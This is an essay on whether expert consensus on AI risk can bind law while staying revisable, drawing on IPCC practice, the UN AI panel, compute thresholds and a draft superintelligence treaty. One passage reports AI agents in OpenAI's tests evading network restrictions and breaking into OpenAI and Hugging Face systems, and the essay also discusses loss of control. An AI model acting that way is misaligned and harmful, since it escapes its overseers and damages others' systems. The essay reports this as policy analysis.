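# Whether expert consensus on AI risk can be binding and still open to revision

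## What it means for an expert consensus to bind

Expert consensus on AI risk is general agreement among qualified people about the harms that advanced artificial intelligence may cause. Governments began to seek such agreement in an organised way at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where they commissioned an international scientific report on the subject. The United Nations and the European Union have since set up their own scientific panels. Most of this work only informs policy. Some proposals would go further and prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, until scientists agree that it is safe. Such a law would have to specify whose agreement counts and what happens when the scientists change their minds.

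The term "AI risk" covers harms that have little in common. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from unreliable answers to loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways nobody can stop or correct. Systemic risks are social harms such as lost jobs and weakened human autonomy. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates the evidence on cyberattacks and fraud as strong, with many recorded incidents, but the evidence on catastrophic risks comes mainly from tests of what models can do and from expert assessments. Experts can therefore base a consensus about fraud on recorded cases, but they have to base one about loss of control largely on judgement. Policymakers face what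 Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

### How experts declare a consensus

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025), a paper addressed to the largest AI research conference, defines scientific consensus as general agreement among the experts in a field, built on rigorous evidence that accumulates over time. It adds two conditions. The process must be legitimate, meaning that the participants are scientists and that other scientists can easily join. It must also be credible, meaning that the agreement comes from evidence and is free from outside coercion. Even when a process meets both conditions, it can be unclear whether the experts agree, because that depends on how agreement is counted.

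The simplest way to make an expert consensus binding is a vote. The American National Standards Institute, which approves technical standards in the United States, lists the options in its *Consensus Vote* as yes, yes with a comment, no, or abstain. On technical questions, a member who votes no must give reasons and, if possible, wording that would resolve the objection. This is close to scientific dissent, which is reasoned disagreement with a consensus by someone qualified to judge the claim.

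Unanimity can mislead, even though it looks like a stricter test. The Open Group's *Overcoming Challenges*, guidance from an industry consortium that writes technology standards, warns that coercion, fear or impatience with the debate can produce a unanimous result. The consortium may instead use a rule it calls "unanimity minus two", under which a proposal passes with up to two members against it, so that no single member can block the rest.

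International standards bodies use a looser test. Their official definition, in the online technical vocabulary Electropedia's entry *consensus* (2013), is general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests", after a process that tries to reconcile conflicting arguments. A note adds that consensus need not imply unanimity. In standards work the "concerned interests" include companies, so a panel on AI risk that borrowed the definition would have to decide whether a sustained objection from an AI developer counts as scientific dissent or as lobbying.

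Experts can also negotiate a text. The best-known case is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for the United Nations. As Bommasani describes it, the authors do not vote. They meet repeatedly until they reach reasoned agreement, and where they cannot, they record the disagreement in the report using standard terms for degrees of likelihood. Governments then review the summary for policymakers line by line, and the scientists can veto any change that departs from the science. Experts may not fully agree with every sentence of a negotiated text. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), for example, represents a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse on every point. A known bias of negotiation is that it can push extreme possibilities out of view, because authors find it easiest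 to agree on expected outcomes with numbers attached. This matters for AI because Bommasani finds that experts disagree most about extreme risks.

Surveys can reveal disagreement that a negotiated joint text would smooth over, because each expert answers separately. In 2022, for example, researchers on language technology polled their own field on controversial questions, including the influence of industry. But the result of a survey is a percentage that depends on who replied, and whoever reports it has to choose the share at which agreement becomes consensus.

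### From advice to veto

None of these procedures obliges anyone to do anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003) distinguishes practical authorities, who claim a right to be obeyed, from experts, who do not and need not even claim a right to be believed. A consensus becomes binding only when a law or treaty attaches a duty to it and breaching that duty has consequences. The consequence need not be a punishment; if a public agency ignores a duty, for example, a court may cancel its decision.

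Lawmakers can give an expert finding any of five levels of legal force: advice, a duty to consider the advice and give reasons for departing from it, a presumption that the affected party can rebut, a trigger that sets off a duty, and a veto. To see how these differ, suppose a panel of scientists agrees that AI models above a certain size give real help to people who attack computer networks. A company has built such a model and asks a national regulator for permission to release it.

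If the finding is only advice, the regulator may license the model without mentioning attackers, and nobody can challenge the licence on that ground. Advice works only by persuading people, but it can still have a lot of influence. IPCC summaries are not legally binding, but once governments have endorsed one, they are not supposed to renegotiate its content in the UN climate talks. Bommasani cites research that attributes a "perceived binding force" to the summaries for this reason.

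Under a duty to consider and give reasons, the regulator can still license the model, but it has to explain in writing why it set the finding aside. A court can cancel a licence issued without an explanation. The judges decide whether the regulator gave adequate reasons, not whether the scientists were right.

A rebuttable presumption shifts the burden of proof to the developer. The regulator treats every model above a set size as helpful to attackers unless its developer shows otherwise, perhaps with trials in which attackers who used the model did no better than those who used a search engine. The outcome depends largely on what proof the regulator will accept, and a company that cannot pay for convincing trials loses even if its model is harmless.

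With a trigger, the legislature decides in advance what follows from an expert finding. The statute might provide that once the panel declares that models above a certain size help attackers, every developer of such a model must guard it against theft and report its test results. The duty then applies without any further decision by an official, even to a harmless model, unless the statute provides an exemption. Triggers can also loosen a rule. A treaty might include a relaxation condition, which lifts its restrictions once scientists agree that a technology is safe.

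With a veto, the panel decides whether the company may release its model, and neither the regulator nor a minister can overrule a refusal. The scientists would then have to weigh matters well outside their finding, such as how useful the same model is to people who defend networks.

The stronger the legal effect of an expert consensus, the more it matters how the consensus is declared. A requirement of unanimity, for example, favours whatever the law provides by default. If all twenty members of a panel must agree that a technology is safe before a ban ends, one dissenter keeps the ban in force, whereas if all twenty must agree that the technology is dangerous before a ban begins, one dissenter keeps it legal.

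### Binding conduct without binding belief

A duty to follow a rule based on a consensus is different from a duty to believe the consensus. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential account of this difference. His paper *The Problem of Authority* addresses how anyone could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. Raz's account of obligation starts from ordinary reasons for acting, such as self-interest, desire or morality, which he calls first-order reasons. Second-order reasons are reasons to act, or not to act, on first-order reasons. A binding directive provides a reason to do what it requires and a second-order reason, which Raz calls an exclusionary reason, not to act on some of the considerations against it.

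An engineer at the company in the example may think that the panel misread its data. She may also want the revenue from the new model and be curious about what it can do. Once the law forbids the model's release, she has a reason not to act on any of this. Whether or not the directive is right, it replaces her own assessment as the basis for what she does, because a legal duty does not depend on whether she agrees with it. She can still think the rule is a mistake and publish a paper arguing so.

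Philosophers disagree about what exclusionary reasons exclude. According to Hatzistavrou, in *Motivation, reconsideration and exclusionary reasons*, Raz stresses that they bar a person from being motivated by certain considerations, while some critics read him as also barring the person from thinking about those considerations. Hatzistavrou proposes that they bar reconsidering the balance of reasons. The critics' reading would be awkward for science, because a rule against considering contrary evidence would come close to governing what researchers believe. Raz's version doesn't have this effect. Hatzistavrou's need not have it either, provided the engineer is barred only from reconsidering whether to comply and can still question whether the panel was right.

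Another objection is that nobody should entirely exclude a valid reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an alternative on which obligations give "presumptive reasons". The person presumes that competing considerations are excluded, but can rebut that presumption under certain conditions of knowledge. An engineer with strong new evidence that the rule was making networks less safe could then take it into account. The risk is that people with money at stake tend to find their own evidence strong. A law can limit that risk by letting someone other than the engineer judge the evidence, for instance through a procedure for exemptions.

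A harder, practical worry is that rules of conduct shape what people study, and so in time what they have grounds to believe. A ban on building models above a certain size also stops the experiments that could show whether such models help attackers. A dissenter can still speak freely, but she can no longer get data from those experiments, and neither can colleagues who suspect that the danger is worse than the panel thought. Private rules can have the same effect. Researchers who want to measure how easily someone could misuse a model often have to break through its safeguards, which violates many companies' terms of service. In May 2024, some 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for protection for such work.

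Despite this worry, Raz's distinction still holds as a point about what a rule demands, but it does not guarantee that dissenters will have evidence to support their views. How much evidence is lost depends on the rule. A duty to report test results adds to what scientists know, whereas a ban on training limits what they can learn unless the law permits some controlled research.

### What a revision changes

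"Open to revision" can refer to the finding, to the number in a rule, or to the rule itself. In the example, the finding is that models above a certain size help attackers, and scientists can revise it whenever new evidence persuades them. The number is the size at which duties begin. A regulator might lower it if developers learn to get the same abilities from smaller models, even though the link between those abilities and attacks is as solid as before. The rule is the decision to impose duties on developers at all and to base them on size. A legislature might drop it because the burden is too heavy or because another test works better. Bommasani similarly leaves the trustworthiness of tests to scientific consensus and treats the burden a policy should impose as a question beyond science.

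A change in one of these does not automatically change the others. Because a legal duty holds independently of its merits, a rule can remain in force after the evidence that led to it has been overturned. If the panel withdraws its finding, the company still has the same duty. Only a revision mechanism, a procedure fixed in advance for making such changes, connects the finding to the duty. A panel that is completely free to correct its findings may still have no power to change the number.

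For AI that number is usually a quantity of computation. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the total used in training measures a model's scale. Under a common rule of thumb, the total is six times the number of adjustable values in the model times the number of text fragments in its training data. A model with 500 billion values and 30 trillion fragments would take about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty or ban applies. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set one at 10²⁶ operations. Developers of models above that threshold had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

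Such a threshold is attractive because, as Raz also argues, people benefit from an authority's decision only if they can tell what it requires without reopening the dispute it was meant to settle. Under a law against "dangerous models", every developer would have to return to the argument about what is dangerous. With a threshold, a developer can calculate its training computation from its own records, and can estimate it before training starts.

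Bommasani reports a clear lack of consensus on whether training compute tracks danger. Some researchers favour compute thresholds if regulators design them well, others reject them as poor proxies for risk, and others would use them only in combination with more direct measures. Training compute has also become a less reliable guide to ability since the thresholds first appeared. Bengio and colleagues found that gains in ability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, including letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can therefore differ widely in ability.

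Some people think experts should only advise, leaving every binding decision to governments. Others think superintelligence should stay banned until scientists agree that it is safe. A third view is that lawmakers should make the binding rules and experts should have limited powers to reopen them, much as the EU's scientific panel can send regulators a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a general-purpose model may pose a systemic risk.

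## The view that expert consensus should advise and never bind

On the advisory view, scientists should report what they know about AI risk and where they disagree, and governments should make every binding decision. United Nations University (2025) says that bodies producing scientific consensus should avoid prescriptive policymaking but still produce findings that apply directly to the decisions governments face. Doing both is hard. Two international assessments of AI risk attempt it, one by a United Nations panel and the other begun at the Bletchley Park summit. The main precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has advised governments since 1988 without the power to give them orders.

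### How the climate panel works

Governments shape an IPCC report before anyone writes it. *Governmental Approval*, which draws on De Pryck's years of watching the panel's plenary sessions, describes how member states first decide whether to commission a report and then approve its outline. Arguments begin at this stage, and oil-producing countries, for instance, have tried to keep the words "fossil fuel" out of outlines.

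Scientists then draft the chapters on their own. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) lists three rounds of review, first by experts, then by experts and governments together, and then by governments alone.

Governments accept the finished chapters as a whole, which according to the IPCC (2024) means that they consider the chapters comprehensive, objective and balanced. They approve the far shorter and more widely read summary for policymakers line by line.

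Approval usually takes a week. The authors and delegates work through the text together, with changes tracked. A delegate may object that a sentence is unclear, favours one perspective, or tells governments what to do. The authors then suggest wording that meets the objection and still matches the underlying chapter. If a few delegations remain unhappy, they may join the authors in a "huddle". If many are unhappy, the chair can set up a formal contact group led by two delegates, one from a developed and one from a developing country. The sentence then goes back to the full meeting, and it passes when nobody asks to speak.

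The scientists' veto over this text is a matter of practice. De Pryck explains that governments cannot in general change a statement without the authors' consent, because the organisation would face severe criticism if they did, but they can agree among themselves to delete it. Delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from the 2014 synthesis report, and became more cooperative only when the authors threatened to resign. The authors can therefore block a false statement more easily than they can stop governments from removing a true one from the summary.

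A country that still disagrees can have its view recorded in a footnote. Most prefer to have it recorded in the minutes of the meeting, because they do not want the summary to name them. Readers of the summary that governments approve see little of the argument behind it.

The procedure is slow and sometimes frustrates the scientists, but it also gives the summaries their "perceived binding force". In 2009 Rajendra Pachauri, who then chaired the IPCC, told a UN summit that all the world's governments had approved its latest report and so had "full ownership of its contents". A government whose delegates have spent a week agreeing to each sentence will find it awkward to dispute them in climate negotiations.

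### The UN panel on AI

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (resolution 79/325), which member states adopted without a vote in August 2025, is the legal basis for the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and it can add shorter thematic briefs. It covers only non-military AI. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose their conflicts of interest.

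Under that formula, the panel could report how often a safety test fails to detect a dangerous model. That figure would help a government decide whether to make the test compulsory, but the panel could not tell the government to do so. The United Nations panel uses the phrase "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" in describing its mandate, and adds that its job is to document both scientific consensus and disagreements. The resolution has no clause about disagreement, so the panel could presumably stop documenting disagreements without breaking its terms of reference.

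The United States opposed the panel and asked for a recorded vote when the Assembly appointed its members on 12 February 2026. The UN record shows 117 votes in favour and 2 against, from the United States and Paraguay, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate cited sovereignty and called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) also quotes her as saying that AI governance "is not a matter for the UN to dictate". Since the panel has no power to dictate anything, the objection makes most sense as a worry that its findings would carry weight anyway.

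An important difference between the panel and the IPCC is that governments do not approve the panel's text. Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that those countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The resulting resolution did not say who would write the panel's rules of procedure, so the panel has to write them itself. At the February vote, the British delegate urged the members to agree on how they would manage differences of opinion and to publish what they decided.

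Independence from governments made the panel fast. It first met in March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July, whereas an IPCC assessment cycle takes six or seven years. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) plans its first comprehensive report for 2027. But no government has approved the text of the preliminary report, so any government can later dispute the findings without having to explain itself. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* outlines a compromise in which an advisory council could add dissenting footnotes to the annual report and change its wording by a two-thirds majority. That would give governments some ownership of the text, but it would also let them outvote its authors.

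### How the UN panel reports disagreement

No member has to endorse every point in the preliminary report, so readers depend on the text to learn where experts disagree. Some passages make the disagreements clearer than others.

The United Nations panel reports that forecasts of AI's economic effects differ by a factor of about ten. Cautious estimates put the gain in productivity at under 1% over ten years, while others project that total output will be 5% to 7% higher over the same period. In one scenario of full automation, output rises roughly tenfold while real wages fall sharply. These figures exaggerate the disagreement somewhat because they do not all measure the same thing. The panel also reports that in a large survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters, most of the disagreement was about how labour markets would absorb AI, and little of it was about how fast AI would advance.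 A finance ministry can use that finding to decide what to measure.

The panel is less consistent on jobs. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. Early in its report the panel treats this contrast as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions, but near the end it lists the labour market among the subjects on which research allows no clear conclusion. The later statement is safer, because the American figure covers only young workers and age could account for some of the difference between the two countries.

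The panel says little about how experts disagree on elections. It describes several cases, including Romania's presidential election, which the country's constitutional court annulled over digital interference. It notes that "some experts" associate such cases with AI and that others contest this, then suggests that the cases "may point to a recurring pattern". A reader cannot tell who the experts are, how many are on each side, or what evidence divides them.

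The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI treats extreme risks similarly. In September 2026 it published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief on an incident at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Between May and July, AI agents in the company's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the brief, no human directed the individual steps. The panel wrote that some experts find outcomes such as human extinction plausible, others dismiss them as highly unlikely, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the odds. In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, the panel stressed that it was not predicting a severe loss of control, and that the uncertainty was not evidence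 that AI would stay controllable.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, object that the panel smoothed over its disagreements. They point out that it gives no threshold for consensus and no rule for handling minority views, and they ask for standard confidence terms like those the IPCC uses. The passage on economic forecasts shows that the panel can present a dispute well. But the disputes in the panel's report are between published studies or unnamed experts, and readers do not learn whether any of the 40 members objected to a finding, so a government cannot tell from the report how firmly the panel stands behind a given sentence.

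### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the 2023 summit, lets its chair settle disagreements. The chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award. Under the rules for the first edition, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair appoints the writers and has final authority over the content, including the wording. Governments nominate an advisory panel, which comments on drafts but does not approve them. Panel members who still disagree after the chair decides can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The report must state where experts agree, and where and why they disagree, but it cannot recommend policies.

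For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development each nominated an adviser. More than 100 experts contributed, and Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the text. The team also publishes shorter updates on particular subjects between editions, including two in late 2025.

The United States declined to back the 2026 edition. Because no government approves the text, the refusal could not block or weaken the report. At an IPCC approval session, by contrast, a delegation that objects to a sentence can hold it up until the others find a compromise, record the objection or drop the sentence. The drawback is that the government with the most direct authority over several leading AI developers has not accepted the report's findings.

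The report and the UN panel also overlap. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and the panel's preliminary report cites the Safety Report repeatedly. Agreement between the two therefore gives a government less reassurance than agreement between two separate groups of experts would.

### Why scientists should not decide

The most basic reason for keeping experts in an advisory role is that science cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. Suppose every member of a panel agrees that releasing a certain model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that would kill a million people, an expected toll of 100 deaths, and that the model would speed up medical research enough to save 500 lives. On a simple count, release saves 400 lives. But a government could reasonably refuse to expose its people to a disaster of that size at any odds, or object that the people who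 would die are not the people who would benefit. The scientists' agreement on the numbers does not settle which choice is right. If their finding that the model was "unsafe" were binding, their own attitude to risk would replace the public's.

One reply is that advice contains value judgements too. Scientists have to decide how much evidence they need before stating a finding, and that should depend partly on how bad it would be to be wrong. They also choose what to write about. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that by choosing the OpenAI incident for its first brief and treating it mainly as a failure to control an AI model, the UN panel steered readers towards technical remedies and away from holding the company liable. The panel did discuss liability, so the complaint is about emphasis, which can still affect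 what a government does next.

Advisers can limit how far their own values shape policy by reporting probabilities and leaving governments to decide which ones are too high, as the IPCC does with its likelihood terms. For the most disputed AI risks, however, the UN panel has no reliable probabilities to report, and its leaders have sometimes gone beyond describing the evidence. At the launch of the preliminary report, Ressa called the risks "too high", which is a judgement about how much danger people should accept. Experts' values can therefore still enter policy through advice, but a parliament that disagrees with those values can reject the advice without breaking the law.

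The argument from democratic legitimacy is that it matters who makes a decision, even if experts would make it well. A binding rule restricts people who may never have agreed to it, and it makes some of them poorer. In a democracy they can vote out the legislators who passed it, but not a scientific panel. The Secretary-General chose the members of the UN panel from more than 2,600 candidates, and the General Assembly, in which undemocratic governments also vote, appointed them. This may be a good way to find knowledgeable, independent advisers, but it does not give them a mandate from the people whose work or business a ban would stop.

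Democracies routinely let unelected judges and central bankers make binding decisions, and drug regulators can keep a medicine off the market. Defenders of the advisory view can answer that a legislature usually sets the powers of such offices and can change them. The powers of an international panel with a veto over AI would be much harder to change, because amending a treaty takes the consent of other states. This is a good argument against a global veto, but a much weaker one against a national expert body with narrow statutory powers, which could be as accountable as a drug regulator.

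Power also attracts people who want to use it for their own ends. Oweke notes that four of the UN panel's 40 members have their main job at large American technology companies. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reports that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed. Ukraine's delegate raised a similar concern about the Russian member, who he said manages a leading state-owned bank. The panel names its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and a private fund), but Tucker and colleagues point out in their critique of the preliminary report that it gives no amounts and no declarations of its members' interests. They add that this is not evidence of capture. Still, if the panel could forbid the release of a model, these connections would be much more useful to a company or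 a government.

The IPCC's history suggests that legal force would also make a panel's reports less candid. Governments resist sentences that could weaken their position in climate negotiations. In 2014 they fought over a graph that grouped emissions by countries' income and a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, had worked. Both bore on the talks that led to the Paris Agreement. Some authors complained that the summary for policymakers had become a summary by policymakers. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that major emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, weakened the message of another summary in 2023. Neither summary had legal force. If a sentence in a summary automatically imposed duties, governments would have more reason to weaken it, and readers would learn less about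 what the scientists believed. These disputes also show that advisory status alone does not protect a text from political pressure. The two AI assessments are better protected because governments do not approve them.

A panel that only advises can also change its mind with little disruption. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its September brief as an unedited version and promised to post updates on the same page, with earlier versions listed below. If it corrects a finding, the correction doesn't immediately change any company's legal duties or force any government to reopen a treaty. A member who comes to doubt the consensus can say so without having to argue for lifting or imposing a ban.

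### How advice enters the law

Advice can shape the law even though the people who give it have no power to make law. *The Politics of Approval*, a study of the last stage of an IPCC assessment, traces how sentences from the IPCC's summaries pass into ministers' speeches, press coverage and government reports, and from there influence negotiations. The study treats the approval session as the last chance to shape that wording, which helps explain why governments send delegates to argue over single words.

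In its September brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says control is lost when people can no longer reliably "direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts on its own. Legislators could easily copy this definition, and companies would then have to work out what it covered. An AI agent that ignores its instructions but still shuts down on command has escaped human control if the definition is met when people lose any one of the three abilities, but not if they must lose all three. The panel could write a useful brief without settling this, but a court would have to settle it before punishing anyone.

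Panels also adopt each other's phrases. The UN panel's report uses the International AI Safety Report's phrase "evidence dilemma" to describe what policymakers face. Governments that disagree about what to do about AI can thus come to describe the problem in the same terms. The effect is modest, but it makes later negotiations easier.

Courts can go further and attach a duty to a scientific finding. De Pryck notes that campaign groups now use the IPCC's summaries as evidence in climate litigation. In the best-known example of a court relying on the IPCC, a case brought by the environmental group Urgenda, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands in 2019 upheld an order that the state cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The number came from the IPCC's 2007 assessment, which gave 25% to 40% as the cut developed countries would need to meet a fairly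 strict climate target. The duty came from European human rights law, and judges, not scientists, decided that the state had breached it.

Defenders of the advisory view think science should acquire legal force this way, with a public institution taking responsibility for the decision. But the case also means that scientists cannot know, when they write down a number, whether a court will later enforce it, and if they revise the number, the court order does not automatically change.

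### When governments ignore the advice

The most common objection to the advisory view is that governments can ignore the advice, and they sometimes do. In 2018 they approved an IPCC report on the effects of 1.5 °C of global warming. The United States then had the minutes record that its approval "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement of all of the findings". At the UN climate conference later that year, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a text that would have "welcomed" the report. The IPCC's approval procedure did not prevent this, and the AI panels have even less to hold governments to because no government approves their reports. Any government can legally set aside the UN panel's findings, although the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said at the launch of its preliminary report that the realities it describes were "impossible to set aside".

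Defenders can reply that binding rules need consent too. A government that will not welcome a report is unlikely to sign a treaty that lets experts overrule it. This is largely true of governments that are hostile from the start, but less true when a willing government signs and a reluctant one succeeds it. The treaty still binds the successor until it withdraws, whereas the successor can drop a policy based on advice as soon as it has the votes.

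A government that is free to ignore expert advice may still restrict AI companies. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce used an export-control directive to make Anthropic, a leading AI developer, disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide. The suspension lasted 18 days. Tucker and colleagues, in the same critique, cite it as a case in which officials imposed and then reversed a measure at their own discretion, without a statutory process. They fear that the UN panel encourages such interventions when it describes existing rules as inadequate for the most advanced models. A panel barred from recommending policies can point out that the current rules are failing but cannot recommend replacements.

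The advisory view is weakest where a mistake would be permanent. A government that ignores a warning about emissions can usually still cut them later, at a higher cost and after more damage, but one that ignored a correct warning about losing control of an AI system might have no later chance to act.

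## The view that expert consensus should decide when a ban ends

A government that fears an irreversible mistake can ban a technology until scientists say it is safe to go ahead. The best-known proposal of this kind for AI is the Statement on Superintelligence, launched in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks. The one-sentence statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development "will be done safely and controllably", as well as strong public support. Because both conditions must be met, either the scientists or the public could keep the ban in force.

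Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The call's first signatories included the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, evangelical leaders, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and Prince Harry. At the same time, the institute released an American poll in which 64% of respondents said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Respondents did not have to say how many scientists would need to agree.

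Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, told the institute that the proposal was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures in a technology whose developers think it might cause human extinction. This description is fair if scientists could agree within a few years, but if they never agree, the demand would in effect be a permanent ban.

A consensus that development "will be done" safely would have to cover the developers' conduct and the competence of whoever supervises them, as well as the technical methods. Scientists might agree that a method for controlling superintelligence works and still doubt that a company racing its rivals would apply it properly.

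Some scientists have called for narrower prohibitions, called red lines. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers agreed that AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their developers. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures launched a Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. In these appeals, scientists use their agreement to ask for a restriction, whereas the Statement makes their agreement a condition for lifting one.

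### The burden of proof

A law can require expert consensus before restricting a technology or before permitting it, and that choice can matter more than what the experts think. If a government asked 100 qualified researchers about a planned AI system, 45 might expect it to be safe, 35 might expect it to be dangerous and 20 might not know. The project would then go ahead under a law that restricts AI only when scientists agree it is dangerous, but not under a law that permits AI only when they agree it is safe.

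California's SB 1047 shows what can happen when the burden of proof falls on those who want a restriction. The bill would have required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost of over $100 million, to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. Bengio and Hinton supported it, while other prominent researchers, including Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger, and wrote that regulation should rest on empirical evidence about what AI systems can do. Newsom did not explicitly ask for a scientific consensus. But with researchers divided, his demand for better evidence let companies continue without the bill's requirements, and he did not sign a milder law until a year later.

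In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that governments that set the standard of evidence too high will systematically neglect some risks. They compare the debate to those over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when industries delayed regulation by calling for more evidence. They propose starting with rules that produce evidence, and list 15 objectives for such rules, such as having developers register their models, assess the risks and report incidents.

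This is a good reply to anyone who wants consensus before the first restriction. It gives much less support to a ban that only consensus can lift, because a company could register its models and report every incident while still training larger ones. The case for a ban has to rest on how bad the worst outcome would be and whether anyone could recover from it.

### A draft treaty with a compute limit

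The most detailed plan for a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty as an example of how the Statement's prohibition could be put into practice. The United States and China would lead the agreement and press other states to join.

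The treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that, so the limits that inspectors would enforce are amounts of computation:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty prohibits training. For further training of an existing model, the limit is 10²³ FLOP.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must first disclose its code, its data and an estimate of the computation. Inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing.
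- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.

If a developer breaks these limits without authorisation, the treaty presumes that it is trying to build superintelligence, whatever it says its purpose was.

The upper limit on training computation is low. The earlier example, a model with 500 billion adjustable values and 30 trillion fragments of training text, would take 90 times the permitted amount. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that amount. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and because algorithms improve each year, so the same computation produces a more capable model. Because algorithms keep improving, the treaty would also restrict some research. Scher and colleagues would rather limit abilities directly, but they do not think anyone yet knows how.

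An Executive Council governs the treaty. Its initial members are the United States and China, and it acts only when both agree. Specialists work for a separate Coalition Technical Body, whose Director-General proposes changes to the thresholds. The Council appoints the Director-General for four years and can recall them. Either country can veto the technical body's decisions.

The one shortcut is that the Director-General can change a threshold immediately if leaving it alone would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

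In practice, this makes the limit quicker to lower than to raise. Suppose the technical body discovers that models trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP can help an amateur design a pathogen. The Director-General can lower the limit to 10²³ the same day. But if, after years of testing models that predate the treaty, the same specialists conclude that 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP is harmless, the emergency power is unlikely to apply, because keeping the old limit endangers nobody. A proposal to raise the limit would then face two possible vetoes.

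An emergency change can take effect quickly without the consent of both governments, but it lasts only a month unless both approve it. If one government suspects that the pathogen finding is a trick to hold back its industry, it can refuse, and on the thirty-first day the limit goes back up to 10²⁴.

Decisions about single training runs favour restriction more strongly. Either country's inspectors can refuse a run between the two thresholds, and the technical body can pause one that shows worrying results. The body can also exempt activities it considers safe, such as medical AI or safety evaluations, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, but either country can veto an exemption.

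The treaty has no end date, and its articles on revision and duration contain no scientific test for lifting the ban. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions in their commentary. One is "an established consensus about the efficacy of ASI-alignment methods", which are methods for making a superintelligence pursue the goals people intend. Others are a research field with a years-long record of solving such problems, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored development project. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Meeting the conditions could take decades.

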